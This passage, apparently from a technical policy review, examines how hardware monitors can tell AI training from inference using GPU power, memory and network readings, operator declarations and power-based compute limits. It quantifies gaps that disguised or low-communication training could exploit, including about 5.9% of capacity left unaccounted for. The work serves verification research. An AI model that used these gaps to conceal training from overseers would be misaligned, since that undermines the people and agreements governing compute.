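A monitor that combines power, memory and network readings is harder to evade than one that uses only one of them. Rahman and Tajdari compared one GPU's own power readings with a wall-socket meter's. For ordinary workloads, the two rose and fell by almost the same amount. For some disguised training, the wall meter also picked up heavy activity in the computer's main processor, which the GPU's sensors can't detect.

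More signals should help monitors tell compute-bound decode from training, since decode would still lack the gradient exchange. They can't help monitors tell the generation phase of reinforcement learning from ordinary inference, because every signal would match. Monitors also need trustworthy readings, and Ansari considers workload classification ready for use only where operators cooperate. Low-communication training weakens monitoring that relies on finding large single sites.

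### Relying on operators' declarations

With declarations, the monitor checks whether work matches what was declared, rather than whether it is training. A new kind of decode would then cause less trouble, because the verifier could record it in advance. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. With prefill included, it flagged 1 of 170 windows, but it was tested on the same windows it had learned from.

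The method needs a recording of every permitted workload, made under the verifier's supervision, but a commercial service may run many models under constantly changing demand. Recordings also go out of date. A monitor based on about four minutes of decode from one day flagged 29% of decode from other days. An alarm doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, because undeclared scientific computing also sets it off. A declaration of "decode" would cover both customer requests and practice answers for reinforcement learning. To tell them apart, inspectors would need records of where the output went.

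### Accounting for all compute

Verifiers could avoid having to tell training from inference by limiting total computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work power readings could fail to rule out. On the A100s they measured, energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format. Power readings therefore give only a loose upper limit on computation, even if the verifier has confirmed the declared format.

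| What the verifier can do or assume | Undeclared work not ruled out, relative to the chip's declared capacity |
|---|---|
| Measure power and confirm the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also rerun the declared work on its own chips | 0.34 |
| Also assume that hidden work resembles two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 |
| Also limit the range of idle power | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work helps only if the monitored chip's clock speed is known, and no method of checking that speed is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. Even the best case leaves a gap of 5.9% of capacity, which at a site with 10,000 A100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposal, in about nine weeks at peak speed.

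Secure counters on the chip would measure operations more directly. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely another four years. Counting operations would suit a cap on total computing, but if an agreement allowed unlimited inference, monitors would still need to know what the operations were for.

### Retesting on new hardware

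When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate, though it probably helped that many of the same workloads ran on several chips. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often fell below 50% accuracy on data-centre chips. All the tests used NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, and both studies of supply current used an H200.

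The roofline model gives another reason to retest, because the same algorithm can have different bottlenecks on different chips. Latent attention at 16 bits is slightly memory-bound on an H100 and compute-bound on an H200. On NVIDIA's Groq 3 chips, even ordinary decode becomes compute-bound at about four tokens per read of the weights. A classifier that learned to associate memory-bound work with inference could therefore fail on such a chip. The prefill results suggest that regulators should also retest when a new algorithm becomes common, even if the hardware stays the same.
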